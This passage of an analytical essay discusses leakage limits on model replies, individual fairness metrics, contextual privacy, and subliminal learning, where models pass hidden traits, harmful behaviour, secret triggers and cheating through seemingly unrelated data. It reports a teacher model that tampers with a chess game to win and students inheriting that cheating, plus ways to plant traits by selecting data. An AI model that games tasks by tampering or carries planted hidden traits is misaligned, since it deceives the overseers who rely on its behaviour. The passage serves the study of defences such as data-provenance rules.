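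Their example defence is based on randomised response, a survey technique that uses coin flips. The program returns the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty string. If t is set to ε divided by the most that one reply could leak, the average leakage stays within ε.

This makes the model much less useful. Suppose that attackers start with four equally likely answers, one of them forbidden, and that the most revealing reply shows which answer is correct. One reply can then leak log 4, or about 1.39. To keep the average leakage at 0.1, the program can return the model's reply only 7% of the time. If the total has to stay within 0.1 over twenty questions with independent replies, that falls to about 0.4%. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's average usefulness falls in the same proportion for every question to which the program applies the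 mechanism. A developer could apply it only to suspicious questions, but would then need a way to identify them.

They also prove a limit for every defence of this kind. Roughly, an honest user can learn more than ε only about matters that the harmful questions leave open, or from replies that make an attacker more confident of a permitted answer. For example, a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need many of the same facts as the poisoner, so a defence that withholds those facts from the poisoner must also withhold most of them from the doctor.

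Glukhov and colleagues compare filtering individual replies to removing names from a database, which failed because attackers could combine sources. They hope that a limit on leakage can do for AI safety what differential privacy did for data. The comparison is apt in that attackers can also combine answers to several questions, but the two guarantees differ in what people must specify first. Differential privacy needs no list of sensitive facts and no assumption about what attackers believe. Information censorship requires judgements about meaning before anything can be proved, because people must specify a set of harmful questions, the forbidden answers to each one and a collection of possible attackers.

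### Fairness and the measure of similarity

Fairness between individuals looks like a natural influence property, since it compares how a system treats two people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, give each pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y), which is small when the two are similar for the decision at hand. A system M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and it is fair if

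D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y,

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With total variation distance as D, if two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 55% and 65%.

Pure differential privacy is the special case of this definition in which datasets replace people, D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities, and d is ε times the number of records in which two datasets differ. Post-processing preserves the guarantee here too.

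Dwork and colleagues had in mind cases such as a credit card company that used an advertising network's data to decide which cards to show new visitors to its website. The network sorted people into 66 groups by income, family and shopping habits. Under their rule, similar people would have similar chances of landing in each group. The company could still pursue its own interests, because it could efficiently compute the most profitable system that satisfies the rule.

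They point out that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the rule. A bank that rejects every applicant therefore passes, just as the poison program passes a noninterference test. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) likewise argues that similar treatment is not enough for fairness.

The distance is the harder problem. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to it one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose one for public debate. Fleisher objects that deciding which similarities matter already requires moral judgements about fairness. A distance learned from people's decisions may also reproduce their unconscious biases, and some values may be impossible to place on a common scale. According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), suitable distances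 are still rarely available in practice, and auditors usually compare people whose recorded data are close.

These objections do not affect the mathematics. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* also argues that fairness should rest on comparisons, and that every failure should leave finite evidence, such as two similar applicants with very different chances. But the proof holds only for the measure of distance between applicants that someone supplies. Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because counting differing records requires no judgment about which ones matter.

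### Privacy that depends on context

Even privacy, which differential privacy was designed to protect, depends partly on what text means. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and Bob later tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's question about custody, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

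Differential privacy with a person as the unit of privacy limits the effect of everything that Alice wrote, but her secret is also in text that Bob wrote. A larger unit helps only if somebody knows how many people hold the secret. Brown and colleagues mention the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists worked on for over a year before publishing. The information was still secret while they discussed it. Even at ε = 0.1 for each journalist, the combined ε for 300 of them is 30, which allows an output's probability to change by a factor of about ten trillion.

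An ideal guarantee would limit the influence of each secret wherever it appeared. But Brown and colleagues point out that this would require knowing where each secret begins and ends, a judgement that differential privacy was designed to avoid.

They draw on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means an appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people shared it. A crisis counsellor may tell the emergency services what a caller said if the caller is in danger, but may not tell a friend. For AI agents that operate a computer, *Capable but Careless* (2026) likewise treats a violation as a breach of the setting's norms, not merely the transmission of sensitive text.

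Information-flow labels can record some of this, such as the sender and the permitted readers, but they can't determine whether a caller is in danger. Developers can train a model to reason about such norms, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that this reduces inappropriate disclosure, but the model still makes the decision. The paper also cites tests of workplace agents in which larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

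Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text that its authors intended for the public. They also suggest adapting a model to one person's private data if only that person will use it. Both proposals control where the data come from and who can use the result, which avoids having to judge each sentence. Restricting a personal model to its owner works well as an information-flow rule, because the owner of a phone or mailbox is usually known. Training only on text meant for the public is harder, because much text on the public web is there by mistake or against somebody's wishes, and the page may not show this.

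### Subliminal learning

A rule about data sources can also work where reading the data fails. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which language models can pass traits to one another through data that seem unrelated to those traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though a filter had removed any reference to the trait. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with negative associations.

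Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could pass a trait from one model to another when their meaning was fixed. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original, and a student model was trained on the rest. Its preference was 19 points higher for dolphins and 11 points higher for eagles than that of a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

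The teacher model that preferred dolphins then paraphrased sentences that insulted them. Its faithful paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points. A filter that checked these paraphrases for affection toward dolphins would have detected hostility instead.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that could be won only by tampering with it. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than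 the text alone. But ordinary text also passed on some skill at counting letters, raising a student's accuracy from 27% to 60%.

#### How reliable the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. They found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when all the parameters were trained. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, also weakened the effect. In one case, a student named wolves in 98% of replies with the system prompt used in training but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

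Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the result about rank came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) throughout. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all the parameters were trained. With 500,000 sequences, the trait also transferred strongly when all the parameters were trained, so the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same default prompt as in training.

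An unreliable channel is still a problem for a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker can choose conditions in which it works. But some of the evidence for hidden signals is weaker than it first appeared. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and filters remove any mention of the trait. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the trait by reading the filtered answers, so phantom transfer may depend on subtle clues in what the answers mean.

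#### Why limits on each record or on total change do not help

Record-level differential privacy offers little protection here because the trait comes from thousands of examples together, far more than group privacy can usefully cover. Treating all of a teacher's output as one record would restore the guarantee, but at a small ε the student could learn almost nothing from the teacher, including what the developer wanted it to learn.

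Developers could try to find and remove the responsible examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested three methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. For one model and a preference for dogs, training on only the 10% of tokens that the best method ranked highest had the same effect as training on the full dataset. For elephants, the same method separated influential from harmless data much less clearly. Removing whole examples worked less well than removing tokens, possibly because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many examples. A rival method was usually better at finding these tokens, but it needs extra teachers with other preferences for comparison. A defender who does not know what trait to look for may not have them.

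Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to students' parameters strengthened the hidden preference in those that had barely acquired it. In a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities had the same effect. They suggest that the preference is a simple change to the model, and that such penalties favour simple changes. Limiting how much the model changes does not control which changes the teacher's data cause.

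#### A rule about the source

Excluding the teacher's output from training avoids these difficulties. If nothing in a student's training depends on the teacher, the student's distribution is the same whatever traits the teacher has. This is noninterference applied to training, and it holds no matter how well the signal is hidden. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest that tracking where data came from may still work where inspecting its content does not.

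The rule has to cover text that a model selects as well as text that the teacher wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a way to plant traits in a model by selecting examples from an ordinary dataset without changing them. A model scores how well each example fits a hidden instruction, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring examples. Training on the selected data gave models new preferences or made them reply in a language that did not appear in the data, and the effect persisted across models with different designs. In information-flow control, this is an implicit flow. Even if every example comes from trusted people, the selection depends on an untrusted model, so the selected dataset should be labeled untrusted.

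The label also has to carry over to later generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied chains in which each model learns from the one before. When the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later students. A developer who checks only the immediate teacher could therefore miss a trait that began several models earlier.

A strict version of this rule would treat every model as untrusted. Feng and colleagues note that developers now use language models to write training data, filter web text, label preferred replies and judge other models' outputs. The strict rule would exclude all of these uses. It would also exclude text of unknown origin, because some of it may come from a model.

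Developers will therefore want exceptions, as they do for agents. They could endorse a teacher's output after testing the teacher directly, which Gisler and colleagues also suggest. A few hundred questions would probably be enough to test for a favourite animal. But Dubiński and colleagues say that secret loyalties, and cheating that appears only in certain tests, are difficult to elicit and measure reliably, so they studied French replies and chess instead. Developers would then be deciding whether to trust a teacher using tests that could miss the traits people fear most.
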